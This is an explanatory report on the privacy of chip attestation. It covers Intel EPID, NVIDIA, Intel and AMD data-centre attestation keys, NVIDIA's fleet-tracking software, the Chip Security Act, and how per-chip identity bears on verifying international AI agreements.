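Each processor ran the EPID joining protocol with Intel from a special enclave to get a unique signing key that belonged to an EPID group. Intel admitted the processor without learning its private key, as Scarlata, Johnson and colleagues explain in *Supporting Third Party Attestation for Intel® SGX*.

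EPID's anonymity depends on the issuer not having the members' private keys. In the glossary of its software kit for other EPID users, Intel describes issuers that generate these keys themselves. An issuer that kept copies could test them against any signature to find out which device made it.

According to the documentation of Intel's attestation service, the relying party first registered with Intel and chose between linkable and unlinkable signatures. The service refused any request that contained the wrong kind. To attest, the processor gave the number of its group, and the relying party fetched that group's signature list from Intel and passed it on. The processor signed a statement about the enclave and added its proofs for the list. The relying party sent all this to Intel, which checked it against the three lists and returned a signed report. The relying party then only had to decide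 whether the enclave contained the software it wanted.

If the signatures were linkable, Intel's report included the processor's pseudonym. Either way, the relying party learned the processor's group but not which member had signed. The group number could also reveal something about the processor's condition, because the service sometimes reported that a group was out of date and pointed to the security advisories affecting it.

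Intel admitted processors to EPID groups, handled revocation, and checked signatures. EPID was designed so that Intel still couldn't tell which processor had made a signature, because none of these roles gave it the processor's secret. But every request to check a signature came from a registered relying party at a known time, so Intel could see which companies were checking SGX enclaves, how often, and which groups the processors belonged to.

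### Chips that leak their own identity

All of this assumes that the chip behaves as specified. *Subversion-Resilient Enhanced Privacy ID*, by Faonio, Fiore and colleagues, points out that users can't check this because they can't inspect the chip or its firmware. The paper treats tampered hardware as a realistic threat, citing the Snowden disclosures about states corrupting security services.

A malicious chip can leak its identity through signatures that pass every check. EPID requires the chip to pick random numbers, and nobody outside can tell whether it does. For example, the chip could encrypt its serial number for an accomplice and keep trying random numbers until the last eight bits of its pseudonym match the first eight bits of the encrypted number, which takes about 256 attempts. It could leak the rest over a few more signatures, and the bits would look random to everyone else.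 The chip could leak its private key in the same way, and the accomplice could then sign false statements as the chip.

An accomplice who already knows the chip's secret can trace the chip even if it doesn't manipulate random numbers. A manufacturer could build in a secret and keep a copy, and the chip could use that secret when it joins the group, or join honestly and switch to it later. The accomplice then tests the secret against signatures, as relying parties do with the keys on the private-key list.

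Faonio and colleagues respond by adding a "sanitizer", a separate machine that handles all the chip's communication. When the chip joins, the sanitizer contributes its own randomness to the secret, so the chip can't end up with a secret chosen in advance. For every signature, the chip has to prove to the sanitizer that it is still using the secret from the joining stage. The sanitizer removes this proof and replaces the randomness in the signature with its own, which destroys any hidden message, before passing the signature on.

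The usual EPID proofs don't allow this replacement because they contain a hash of the chip's random values, and changing those values means computing a new answer, which requires the secret. Faonio and colleagues therefore use another type of zero-knowledge proof, which anyone can re-randomise. With an empty signature list, their signatures contain 28 group elements instead of 8. But each list entry adds only two elements instead of five, so their signatures are shorter when the list has seven or more entries.

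The sanitizer holds no secrets, so an attacker who reads its memory can't break the scheme. Several sanitizers can work in a row, and only one of them needs good randomness that the attacker doesn't know. A company could run one on the gateway between its network and the internet, or use another manufacturer's processor to sanitize Intel's signatures.

Camenisch and colleagues had earlier dealt with dishonest TPMs by dividing the secret between the TPM and its host. Faonio and colleagues argue that this suits TPMs better than SGX. A TPM and the main processor usually come from different manufacturers, so a user might reasonably trust one and not the other. An SGX enclave runs on the main processor itself, so the other half of the secret would have to be on another machine, and exchanging messages between the two would slow each signature.

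A sanitizer can't stop every leak. A chip can send a message by refusing to sign at chosen times, so the security proofs assume that it always produces valid signatures. Faonio and colleagues argue that the sanitizer should treat any error as a warning sign. The sanitizer must also be trustworthy, since it could mark the signatures itself.

### Why Intel withdrew EPID

Intel moved its servers away from EPID because customers wanted to run attestation themselves. According to Intel's guide to the replacement, some organisations run large parts of their networks without internet access, and some don't want to leave trust decisions to a third party. Intel's service was a poor fit for both because the relying party had to send every signature to Intel.

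Intel dropped EPID from the third generation of its Xeon Scalable data-centre processors and said that all later generations would also lack it. These processors support only the replacement, which uses an ordinary signature method called ECDSA and lets customers build their own attestation services. Intel said in 2022 that it made the change mainly because data-centre customers had already moved to ECDSA, which gave them more control and made them less reliant on Intel's infrastructure. Consumer processors with SGX and the smaller Xeon E servers still supported EPID.

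Intel later closed the service for those processors too. According to its *End of Life Announcement*, it restricted the version for software developers from 29 September 2024 and shut down the whole service on 2 April 2025. Intel explained that by then many of the products that relied on EPID were too old for it to service, and newer products supported only the replacement.

None of these reasons concerns a weakness in EPID's anonymity, and in 2024 Intel still listed "increased privacy protections" among EPID's features. SGX customers depended on Intel because Intel had chosen to check their signatures centrally. EPID didn't require this, since anyone with the group public key and the current revocation lists can check a signature. Intel's software kit for other EPID users leaves the checking to the relying party.

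Intel could perhaps have given its data-centre customers a way to check EPID signatures themselves. But those customers had less reason to want anonymous signatures, because a company that checks its own servers already knows which machine is which. Intel said the EPID service was meant for "privacy focused" uses on PCs and workstations, where identifying the machine can identify the person using it.

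## Which identity do today's data-centre chips show, and to whom?

In a cloud data centre, the company that checks a server's attestation is often a customer renting a virtual machine on that server. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on the cloud operator's hardware, sometimes alongside other customers' virtual machines. Attestation matters most to customers who use confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the operator can't read it.

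Chips from NVIDIA, Intel and AMD all attest with ordinary signatures. The evidence from NVIDIA's GPUs and Intel's current server processors identifies the individual device. AMD's server processors can sign either with a key that identifies the chip or with one shared by all the cloud provider's processors of the same type, in which case customers can't tell one chip from another.

### NVIDIA GPUs

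The customer's software collects the evidence from inside the virtual machine. Intel (2026) describes the process for NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs in the guide to Trust Authority, its attestation service. The software requests a signed report and a certificate chain for each GPU from NVIDIA's driver, and one request can cover up to eight GPUs. It sends everything to Intel, which normally forwards the GPU evidence to a similar service at NVIDIA. NVIDIA checks the evidence and returns a token, a signed summary of the results.

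The certificate chain connects the individual GPU to NVIDIA's root key. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields a token can contain, the checker confirms that the certificates come from NVIDIA and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them. It also compares a firmware identifier in the certificate with the report. In Intel's sample token, the GPU's chain expires on 31 December 9999, so it won't expire during the hardware's lifetime.

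Anyone with the raw evidence can therefore recognise the GPU by its certificate. The token contains the results of checking that certificate, not the certificate itself, but it has its own identifiers.

| Field | Where it appears | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Device certificate | Raw evidence | One GPU |
| Universal entity ID (ueid) | Tokens from NVIDIA's service, versions 1.0 to 3.0 | One GPU, judging by Intel's sample |
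| GPU UUID | Tokens, version 1.0 only | One GPU |
| Switch interfaces | Tokens, version 3.0, optional | The GPU's links to the switches that connect it to other GPUs |
| Hardware model | Tokens | A type of GPU |
| Driver and firmware versions | Tokens | Every GPU with the same software |

The UUID (universally unique identifier) identifies a single GPU. NVIDIA left it out of versions 2.0 and 3.0, but the GPUs still weren't anonymous because the ueid remained. NVIDIA doesn't explain in its list how it produces the ueid. In Intel's sample, two GPUs of the same model with the same driver and firmware have different 48-digit ueids, so the ueid can't stand for a model or a software version. If a GPU keeps its ueid from one token to the next, as the name implies, anyone who collects tokens can recognise that GPU. The switch interfaces might also reveal which GPUs share a machine.

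The customer who rents the GPU already has the raw evidence, so the token's contents matter more to third parties, who may see only the token. For example, a company that runs a chatbot might show its users a token as proof that their conversations stay private, and those users would also learn from the ueid which GPU the company was using.

Customers can request a combined token that covers the processor as well. Intel recommends this because a GPU depends on the processor to protect the virtual machine around it. The combined token also shows which GPUs were serving the same virtual machine.

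NVIDIA receives the certificate of every GPU that its service checks. It can often connect the GPU to a customer too. Intel strongly recommends that customers include their own NVIDIA access key in production requests, and Intel passes that key on to NVIDIA.

Checking the evidence locally keeps the report from NVIDIA but can still reveal the GPU's identity to it. Intel offers a local verifier that doesn't call NVIDIA's attestation service, but it still gets approved measurements and certificate statuses from NVIDIA. To learn whether NVIDIA has revoked a GPU's certificate, the verifier has to specify the certificate. It also sends a fresh challenge with each request, so it can't reuse an old answer. NVIDIA can therefore learn that somebody is attesting a particular GPU, and when.

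### Intel server processors

Intel has replaced EPID with a scheme that lacks its anonymity. The new scheme covers both SGX, which protects single programs, and the newer TDX, which protects whole virtual machines.

The main key is the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), for which Intel signs a certificate. According to Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4*, each PCK is unique to one processor or one "platform instance" (which can be a server with several processors), and to the version of the hardware and firmware that the security depends on.

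A server uses its PCK to certify a separate attestation key, and signs customers' attestations with that key. The relying party follows the chain from the signed statement to the attestation key, then to the PCK certificate and finally to Intel. A server could create a new attestation key for every customer, but each chain would still lead to the same PCK certificate.

The PCK changes when the operator updates the firmware, so the public key alone would identify a server only until the next update. But the certificate also contains the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), according to the code of docs.rs' *sgx 0.6.1*, a library for reading these certificates. Intel defines the PPID as independent of the firmware version, so a relying party can match certificates from before and after an update to the same server.

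There is also a Platform Instance ID (PIID), which the operator can change with a factory reset of SGX. According to a comment in the library's code, the PIID appears only in the certificates of multiprocessor servers. That comment may be out of date, because the library follows version 1.4 of Intel's certificate specification and Intel has since published version 1.5.

Reading the PIID takes no special access. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by the moderator Benny_Intel on Intel's developer forum, announces a tool that extracts the PIID from PCK certificates and from attestations. A customer who receives an attestation containing the PIID can therefore use that ID to recognise the server.

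Intel can identify the server too. When an operator registers a server with several processors, Intel receives a manifest containing the platform's root keys and data proving that the hardware is genuine. Intel returns the server's PPID, then derives the PCK from the root keys. Under one arrangement Intel describes, it discards the root keys immediately afterwards but keeps other data about the platform.

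Under EPID, Intel didn't know the private keys but saw every request to check a signature. Now Intel derives each server's private key itself and certifies each server individually, so users have to trust Intel not to sign in a server's name, but Intel no longer has to see the attestations.

### Signing for a particular machine

The evidence from an Intel server shows that the processor is genuine and gives its PPID or PIID, but even these identifiers don't tell a customer who runs the server or where it is. A customer who pays for a machine in a well-guarded data centre could receive valid evidence from the same model of server in somebody's garage.

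The difference matters because confidential computing offers weaker protection against people who can physically tamper with the machine. Flashbots, which runs services for the Ethereum blockchain on rented TDX machines, has designed its own protocol for proving which data centre a machine belongs to. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that Google Cloud's attestation had no real endorsement from the operator for either TDX or AMD's equivalent.

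Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that a certain machine belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), all of Intel, set out the format in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft for the internet's standards body. Cloud providers, other owners or the companies that manage their machines sign the endorsements, and Intel does not.

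Each endorsement covers a single machine and contains its PIID, the owner's name and the dates between which the statement is valid. The name should preferably be an internet domain that the owner controls, such as aws.amazon.com. When a customer checks an attestation from the machine, the software compares the PIID in the evidence with the one in the endorsement. If they match exactly and the signature is valid, the software adds the owner's name to its results.

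The customer still has to decide whose signatures to trust. The signer and the owner can be different organisations, and the draft leaves the customer to reject combinations that look wrong. An endorsement shows that a trusted signer linked this machine to this owner, but not where the machine is.

Another difficulty is that the draft provides no way to withdraw an endorsement before it expires. Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes, but Intel's tool for creating endorsements defaults to five years. They also recommend a factory reset when a machine changes hands, since this gives it a new PIID that won't match any old endorsement. If a cloud provider sold a server without resetting it, the old endorsement could continue to list the provider as the owner for years.

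The reset that protects against outdated endorsements would give a machine a new PIID, so an inspector who keeps a list of PIIDs would see a machine she has already counted under a new number. She would do better to record the PPID as well, provided it survives the reset.

Bronk and colleagues acknowledge that the PIID lets others follow a machine from one attestation to the next, and that everyone who receives an endorsement learns whose machine it is. They advise issuers to consider whether this loss of privacy is acceptable before giving endorsements to people they don't trust. An operator that published endorsements for all its servers would in effect publish a signed inventory of their processors, but not of the GPUs attached to them.

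### AMD's two keys

AMD's equivalent of TDX, SEV-SNP, can sign attestation reports with either of two keys, which AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) defines. The Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) is unique to one chip running one version of the firmware. The Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) is unique to one cloud provider and firmware version, which means many chips can have the same key.

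A chip derives its VCEK from secrets inside it. To download the matching certificate from AMD, a relying party must give the chip's hardware ID, according to a wiki page of the IETF, the internet's standards body. The ID is 64 bytes long in the page's example. AMD therefore learns which chip somebody is interested in, unless the relying party already has the certificate from another source. AMD's service offers no way to list all the chips it has certificates for, so an inspector couldn't use it to find chips she didn't know about.

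For the VLEK, AMD keeps a secret 256-bit seed for each combination of cloud provider and processor generation, such as Milan. The provider proves its identity to AMD's key service, obtains key material derived from the seed, and loads that material into its chips. All the provider's Milan processors with the same firmware version then sign with the same key.

The two certificates have nearly the same format, but one identifies the chip and the other identifies the cloud.

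| Certificate field | VCEK | VLEK |
|---|---|---|
| Subject name | SEV-VCEK | SEV-VLEK |
| Certificate serial number | 0 | 0 |
| Product name, such as Milan-B0 | Yes | Yes |
| Firmware security levels | Yes | Yes |
| Chip's hardware ID | Yes | No |
| Cloud provider's ID | No | Yes |

### Masking the chip

An attestation report signed with a VLEK can still identify the chip, because the report also has a field for the chip's ID. The operator can turn on a setting that fills this field with zeros. Another setting, MaskChipKey, stops the chip from using its VCEK for attestation.

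An operator that wants to hide its chips' identities needs to zero the ID and also stop each chip from signing with its VCEK, because the VCEK's public key would still identify the chip.

Cloud operators have made different choices about whether to show a chip's identity. *Attestation Azure, GCP and AWS really implement*, a comparison by enclaive, which sells confidential-computing software, found that Amazon's cloud signs with a VLEK and zeroes the chip ID, while Microsoft's and Google's sign with the VCEK and show it. It found all three using Milan processors, so the hardware doesn't explain the difference. The comparison is undated, though it refers to AMD's specification of January 2025, and the operators may have changed their settings since.

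The Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* explains that a customer's virtual machine can specify whether it wants a signature from the VCEK or the VLEK. But the operator decides whether to load a VLEK and whether to block the VCEK. If the operator blocks the VCEK, a customer can't get a signature that identifies the chip, and neither could an inspector with only a customer's access.

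Other fields in the report still reveal something about where it came from. Each virtual machine keeps the same report ID for its lifetime, so a relying party can tell when two reports came from the same virtual machine. If the customer shuts it down and starts another on the same chip, the new one gets a different ID. Firmware versions also narrow down which chips could have produced the report, as in any attestation. In enclaive's comparison, Amazon's processors reported newer microcode (the low-level instructions inside a processor) than Microsoft's and Google's did.

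### Anonymity from a shared key

A VLEK gives chips a kind of group anonymity without a group signature. The relying party learns that one of Amazon's Milan processors signed, but nothing in the signature could reveal which one. This needs no zero-knowledge proofs, and the chip signs as quickly as with any other ordinary key.

Camenisch ruled out this arrangement for TPMs because a single stolen key would let anyone imitate a genuine device. AMD has limited the potential damage by sharing each key among a smaller group of chips. Someone who extracted Amazon's VLEK for Milan could imitate only Amazon's Milan processors, and only at certain firmware versions. The provider also guards the data centres that hold these chips, whereas anyone can buy a laptop with a TPM and take it apart.

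But a shared key lacks most of what DAA and EPID offer besides anonymity. If a VLEK leaks from one chip, relying parties can't ban that chip alone. They have to distrust every chip that uses the key until the provider switches to a new key. A shared key also provides no pseudonyms, so an inspector who had only the reports couldn't tell how many chips had signed them.

Unlike DAA, a VLEK doesn't hide the chip from everyone. The cloud operator knows from its own records which machine ran which virtual machine, so it can trace a report to its chip. AMD can't do this from the signature, but it holds the seed from which it derives the shared key, so customers have to trust AMD not to sign reports itself.

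The VLEK was probably meant at least partly to hide the chip's identity, though AMD's certificate definition doesn't give a reason for using one. The revision history in AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) shows that AMD introduced MaskChipKey in August 2022 and the VLEK that November. A cloud that used MaskChipKey to turn off the VCEK would have needed another key to sign with.

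Another reason may have been that virtual machines move between servers. The same revision let virtual machines derive other keys from the VLEK, for example to encrypt stored data. A key derived from a VCEK is available on only one chip, so a virtual machine that moved to another server would lose access to it. If the key came from a VLEK, another of the provider's chips could derive it again.

A VLEK also partly serves the purpose of Intel's ownership endorsements. Its certificate names the cloud provider, so customers can check that the processor has a key AMD issued for that provider. This proves a connection to the provider while keeping the machine anonymous, whereas Intel's method requires the operator to reveal an identifier for the particular machine before it can prove ownership. However, AMD has to know the provider and issue the key.

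### Who can tell the chips apart

Cloud operators can identify their own machines whatever the attestation evidence contains, because they have the hardware and keep records of it. The contents of the evidence matter more for whether customers and chipmakers can identify the machines.

| Evidence | Customer | Cloud operator | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPU | Each GPU, by its certificate | Each GPU | Each GPU, and often which ones somebody is checking |
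| Intel server processor | Each processor or server, by its PPID | Each server | Each processor or server, but not necessarily when somebody checks it |
| AMD processor signing with a VCEK | Each chip, by its hardware ID | Each chip | Each chip whose certificate somebody requests |
| AMD processor signing with a VLEK, chip ID masked | Only the provider, product and firmware version | Each chip, from its own records | Only the provider, product and firmware version |

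## What could per-chip identity expose about a commercial operator?

Unlike PCs, data-centre GPUs seldom have a single user, so the secrets they can expose mostly belong to companies and governments. Personal, commercial and national secrets need different protection, even though people call protecting any of them "privacy".

### Whose secret is it?

DAA's designers wanted to stop anyone from tracking a person through a computer that only that person uses. A data-centre GPU may serve thousands of people a day, so knowing its identity reveals almost nothing about any of them. But if, for example, someone rents one GPU for months and uses it to run two websites under different names, attestations with the same identifier would link the two sites.

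Commercial secrecy matters for nearly every data-centre GPU. An operator may not want rivals, suppliers or customers to know how many chips it has, where they are, how busy they are, or whose machines it resells.

National secrecy matters for fewer chips, mainly those used by armed forces, intelligence agencies and their contractors. The number of these chips could reveal a state's capabilities, and their location could give an enemy a target. A company may let a regulator learn its secrets if the law punishes leaks, but a government has much less reason to trust an inspector who answers to a rival state.

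### What a customer can work out

Customers who rent NVIDIA GPUs can recognise each one by its certificate, so a customer could keep a list of every GPU it has rented. A shared key such as AMD's VLEK can instead hide which processor a customer is using.

If a customer keeps getting the same GPUs, the operator may have few others of that type, or its software may tend to assign returning customers to the same machines. An attacker who had found a weakness in one machine could also tell when they were on it again.

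The list can also show that chips have moved. Cloud customers usually choose the region they rent in, so if a GPU from a Singapore rental later turns up in Frankfurt, the operator has probably moved it. If it turns up at a different cloud company, one company may have sold it to the other, or may be reselling the other's capacity.

A GPU's model gives a rough idea of its age, and the list can narrow this down. A chip that the customer first saw three years ago is at least three years old, even if the operator's advertising suggests it is newer. The customer could use this to argue for a lower price.

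Customers can also pool their lists, and outsiders may be able to build their own from attestation tokens that companies publish.

### Estimating the size of a fleet

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many GPUs an operator has if the GPUs have stable identifiers.

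As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a customer sees 200 chips in one rental and 200 in a later one, and 4 chips appear in both. Those 4 are 2% of the second rental. If the second rental is a fair sample of the fleet, the 200 chips from the first rental are also about 2% of the fleet:

Fleet size ≈ 200 × 200 / 4 = 10,000

With only 4 matches, luck has a large effect on the estimate, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 4,000 to 37,000 chips. If the customer had rented 1,000 chips each time and seen 100 of them twice, the estimate would still be 10,000, but the interval would narrow to about 8,400 to 12,000.

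The calculation assumes that the operator assigns chips at random from the whole fleet, and that the fleet doesn't change between rentals. Neither may be true of a real cloud. If the operator tends to give returning customers the same machines, there will be too many matches and the estimate will be too low. With 40 matches instead of 4, the same formula gives only 1,000 chips. If the operator replaces many of its chips between rentals, there will be too few matches and the estimate will be too high.

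Many GPUs also come in servers of eight, so a customer who rents 200 chips as whole servers is sampling only 25 servers, and the result is less certain than the number of chips suggests. A customer who always rents in one region learns only about the chips in that region. A rival could still learn a lot by repeating the exercise every few months, because even a biased estimate can show whether a fleet is growing.

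### NVIDIA's fleet software

Customers have to infer this information from samples, but NVIDIA can get much of it directly from operators that install its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence.

In December 2025, Reuters reported in The Standard that NVIDIA had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. NVIDIA presented it as an optional service that customers would install to monitor the health of their GPUs. The company promised to publish the code of the software agent that runs on customers' machines, and said that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

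NVIDIA has since released the service free of charge. The agent sends measurements to NVIDIA's cloud, where the operator can view its GPUs by site. Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs also attest daily or on demand, which only those two generations support; the older Hopper chips don't. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects, and much of it would interest a competitor.

| What the agent collects | What it could show about the operator |
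|---|---|
| Serial number and UUID of each GPU | How many GPUs it has, and which ones |
| Public IP address | Roughly where each machine is |
| Identifier that the machine keeps after a restart | Which GPUs have moved between machines |
| Memory use | How busy the GPUs are |
| Memory errors over the GPU's lifetime | Which GPUs are wearing out |

NVIDIA suggests using the error counts to decide which GPUs to retire first. A supplier could also use them to predict when an operator will need replacements.

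According to the Reuters report, the software estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to exchange messages with NVIDIA's servers. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives one millisecond after the server sent its challenge, the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. An operator can disguise an IP address by routing traffic through another country. It can also delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but it can't make the signal travel faster.

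The reply also has to identify the chip. Otherwise, an operator could ship thousands of GPUs elsewhere and keep one near the server to reply for all of them.

The software has become less optional. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls.

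NVIDIA said the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to companies that don't comply. The software can't switch off a smuggled chip, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* suggests NVIDIA could probably use the data to work out how the chip got there.

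### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes three ways to comply: data centre inspections, company declarations, or signals from the chips themselves.

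The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Its supporters hoped to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, but accounts differ on their progress. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version already included it. Two days later, Newsroom America described it as still under consideration for that version. By the end of the month, lawmakers were circulating revised wording for the final defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

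The bill gained support that autumn from a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based NVIDIA customer that the US Justice Department is investigating for suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers with NVIDIA chips into China (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He denied that the company had knowingly diverted any, and blamed a supply chain in which the buyer might be "our customers' customers' customer".

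The measure could still fail despite that support. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* notes that another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, was dropped from the previous year's final defence bill.

Supporters of chip tracking argue that smuggling is too large a problem to ignore and that tracking is cheap. *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. It argues that a software update alone could locate a chip to within about 50 miles, and that prototypes already run on NVIDIA's H100. It also argues that the United States could export more freely to friendly countries if it could check where the chips were.

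Opponents doubt that tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Other trade associations wanted the technology validated at a global scale first, and warned that the rules could make American chipmakers less competitive. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) quotes an NVIDIA statement that plays down the known diversion as tiny compared with the computing capacity China already has.

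NVIDIA may have fewer technical doubts than the association. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that NVIDIA's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", but that they never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond when journalists asked about it. Its fleet software shows that at least country-level location is practical for operators that cooperate. The software can't show whether the method would work against operators that don't cooperate, which is a harder question.

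Secrecy concerns cover both what tracking reveals and what it might lead to. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that chipmakers would keep the location data themselves and would contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It adds that operators already give companies like NVIDIA much more sensitive data, such as power readings that could reveal when a model is training. This is a good argument about operators that already use Fleet Intelligence, which sends NVIDIA their IP addresses. But an operator that has refused to install such software would be disclosing information it now withholds.

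Critics also fear that tracking will turn into control. The bill rules out requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area, but this wouldn't bind a later Congress. According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before going online. Foreign governments have similar worries. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether its chips contain backdoors, which NVIDIA denies.

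### Is it enough to cover only high-end chips?

Researchers who propose chip registries, which list individual AI chips with their owners and locations, often respond to the concern about tracking people by saying that a registry could be limited to high-end chips and so affect few private individuals. This is a good answer, because few people own chips that expensive. The estimated 140,000 smuggled chips are estimated to be worth $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. A registry could leave out laptops and gaming cards. It would still need rules for people who rent high-end chips, but it could list the chips' owners without naming their customers.

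Limiting the registry to high-end chips does little for commercial secrecy, because those are the chips rivals want to know about. Who can read the registry matters more. A regulator that publishes only national totals reveals little about any one company. A chipmaker is a more awkward choice, because it sells to the operators it would monitor, and knowing how many chips a customer has could help it in negotiations.

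Other governments may also want the information. According to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, Malaysia's trade minister has urged NVIDIA to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent illegal re-exports. An operator might trust one recipient with its data but not another.

The limit may not protect national secrecy at all. A military that trains large models needs the same high-end chips as a commercial laboratory, so the registry would cover them. Locating chips only to within 50 miles wouldn't hide how many the military had, and it would hide the exact building only if the area had more than one suitable data centre.

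The Chip Security Act includes alternatives for sites cut off from the internet. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund lists on-site audits and certifications by US-headquartered companies that keep secure control of the chips. Certification might suit an American intelligence contractor, since no outsider would have to enter the site. A foreign military would have to let an auditor in or trust an American company with the information. A treaty could exempt military sites altogether, but governments could then hide chips from the count by putting them there.

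## Why does compute accounting need to tell chips apart?

Most proposals for verifying rules on AI development depend on chips' identities, which operators may want to keep private. These rules usually concern training, in which a model learns from data. The largest training runs use thousands of AI chips for weeks or months. An inspector who knows where nearly all the chips are and what each one has been doing can conclude that nobody has used them for a large secret run.

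### What the proposals ask of chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a scheme that relies on identifying individual chips throughout. An international body would count AI chips as they left the factory and record each chip's unique number and owner in a directory. The chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights (the numbers the model has learned so far) in the chip's memory and keep a hash of the snapshot. Inspectors would pick chips from the directory at random and examine them on site or at a neutral location.

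An inspector would first compare the chip's serial number with the one she had asked for. A match shows that she has the chip she chose and that its owner hasn't secretly resold it. She would then copy the stored hashes, and the operator would have to show which training run produced each snapshot. Finally, she would look for physical signs of tampering.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) leave more room for other methods. They describe layers of verification that use the chips' own security features, devices attached to the chips, or information from staff. Operators would declare their large clusters (groups of connected chips) and what they use them for. Baker and colleagues consider a list of individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary. For example, power meter readings could be evidence that a data centre did more computing than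 its operator declared, whichever chips it used. But to make sure that nobody diverts chips to a hidden cluster, they propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, perhaps using unique IDs that are hard to fake.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to locate AI chips. The first is a registry of chips and their locations, backed by inspectors who visit data centres and confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is there. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such a registry within a year. The second is for chips to prove their location remotely by answering timed messages and signing each answer with a private key. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take at least two years, because the key would have to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

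In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also want hardware to report how much computing a training run used and how its chips were connected.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Physical inspections could start now. Chip registries and software location checks need engineering work but no fundamental research. Tamper-resistant counters of a chip's operations, proofs of how a company trained a model, and hardware off-switches still need research and development. These are one author's ratings, drawn from published work, but they broadly agree with Scher and Thiergart's on inspections and registries.

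Each request needs different information about the chip that answers it.

| What the inspector uses | What she wants to know | Does she need to tell chips apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Registry check | Whether each listed chip is still with its owner | Yes |
| Location check | Where a listed chip is | Yes |
| Signed compute totals | How much computing a whole fleet did | Yes |
| Workload certificates | Which code and data produced a certain model | Only to make sure that no certificates are missing |
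| Confidential test of a model | Whether the model passes | No |
| Compliance lock | Whether chips will refuse forbidden work | No, if every chip has a working lock |

### Where genuineness is enough

A workload certificate is a signed record of how a chip produced a result. A company could use one to prove that it trained a model with approved code and data. Any genuine chip with the right firmware can sign the certificate, and the proof does not depend on which chip signed it.

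Inspectors don't need to tell chips apart for confidential tests either. An inspector can use confidential computing to test a company's model without seeing the weights or revealing her test questions to the company. She needs to know that the hardware is genuine and runs the program both sides approved. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

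Prohibitions are harder to verify because a company can show valid certificates for one model while withholding those for another. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a protected count of the certificates it has signed. The inspector could compare this count with the number of certificates she has received, but only if she knows which ones came from that chip. For clusters, they suggest that the processor in charge list the identities of all the connected chips in the certificate, which would reveal an unauthorised addition or omission.

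Chips might also enforce rules themselves, for example by not running without a current licence. Scher and Thiergart point out that regulators who could govern chips this way might not need to locate them. Anonymous attestation would then be enough, since every genuine chip would enforce the rules wherever it was.

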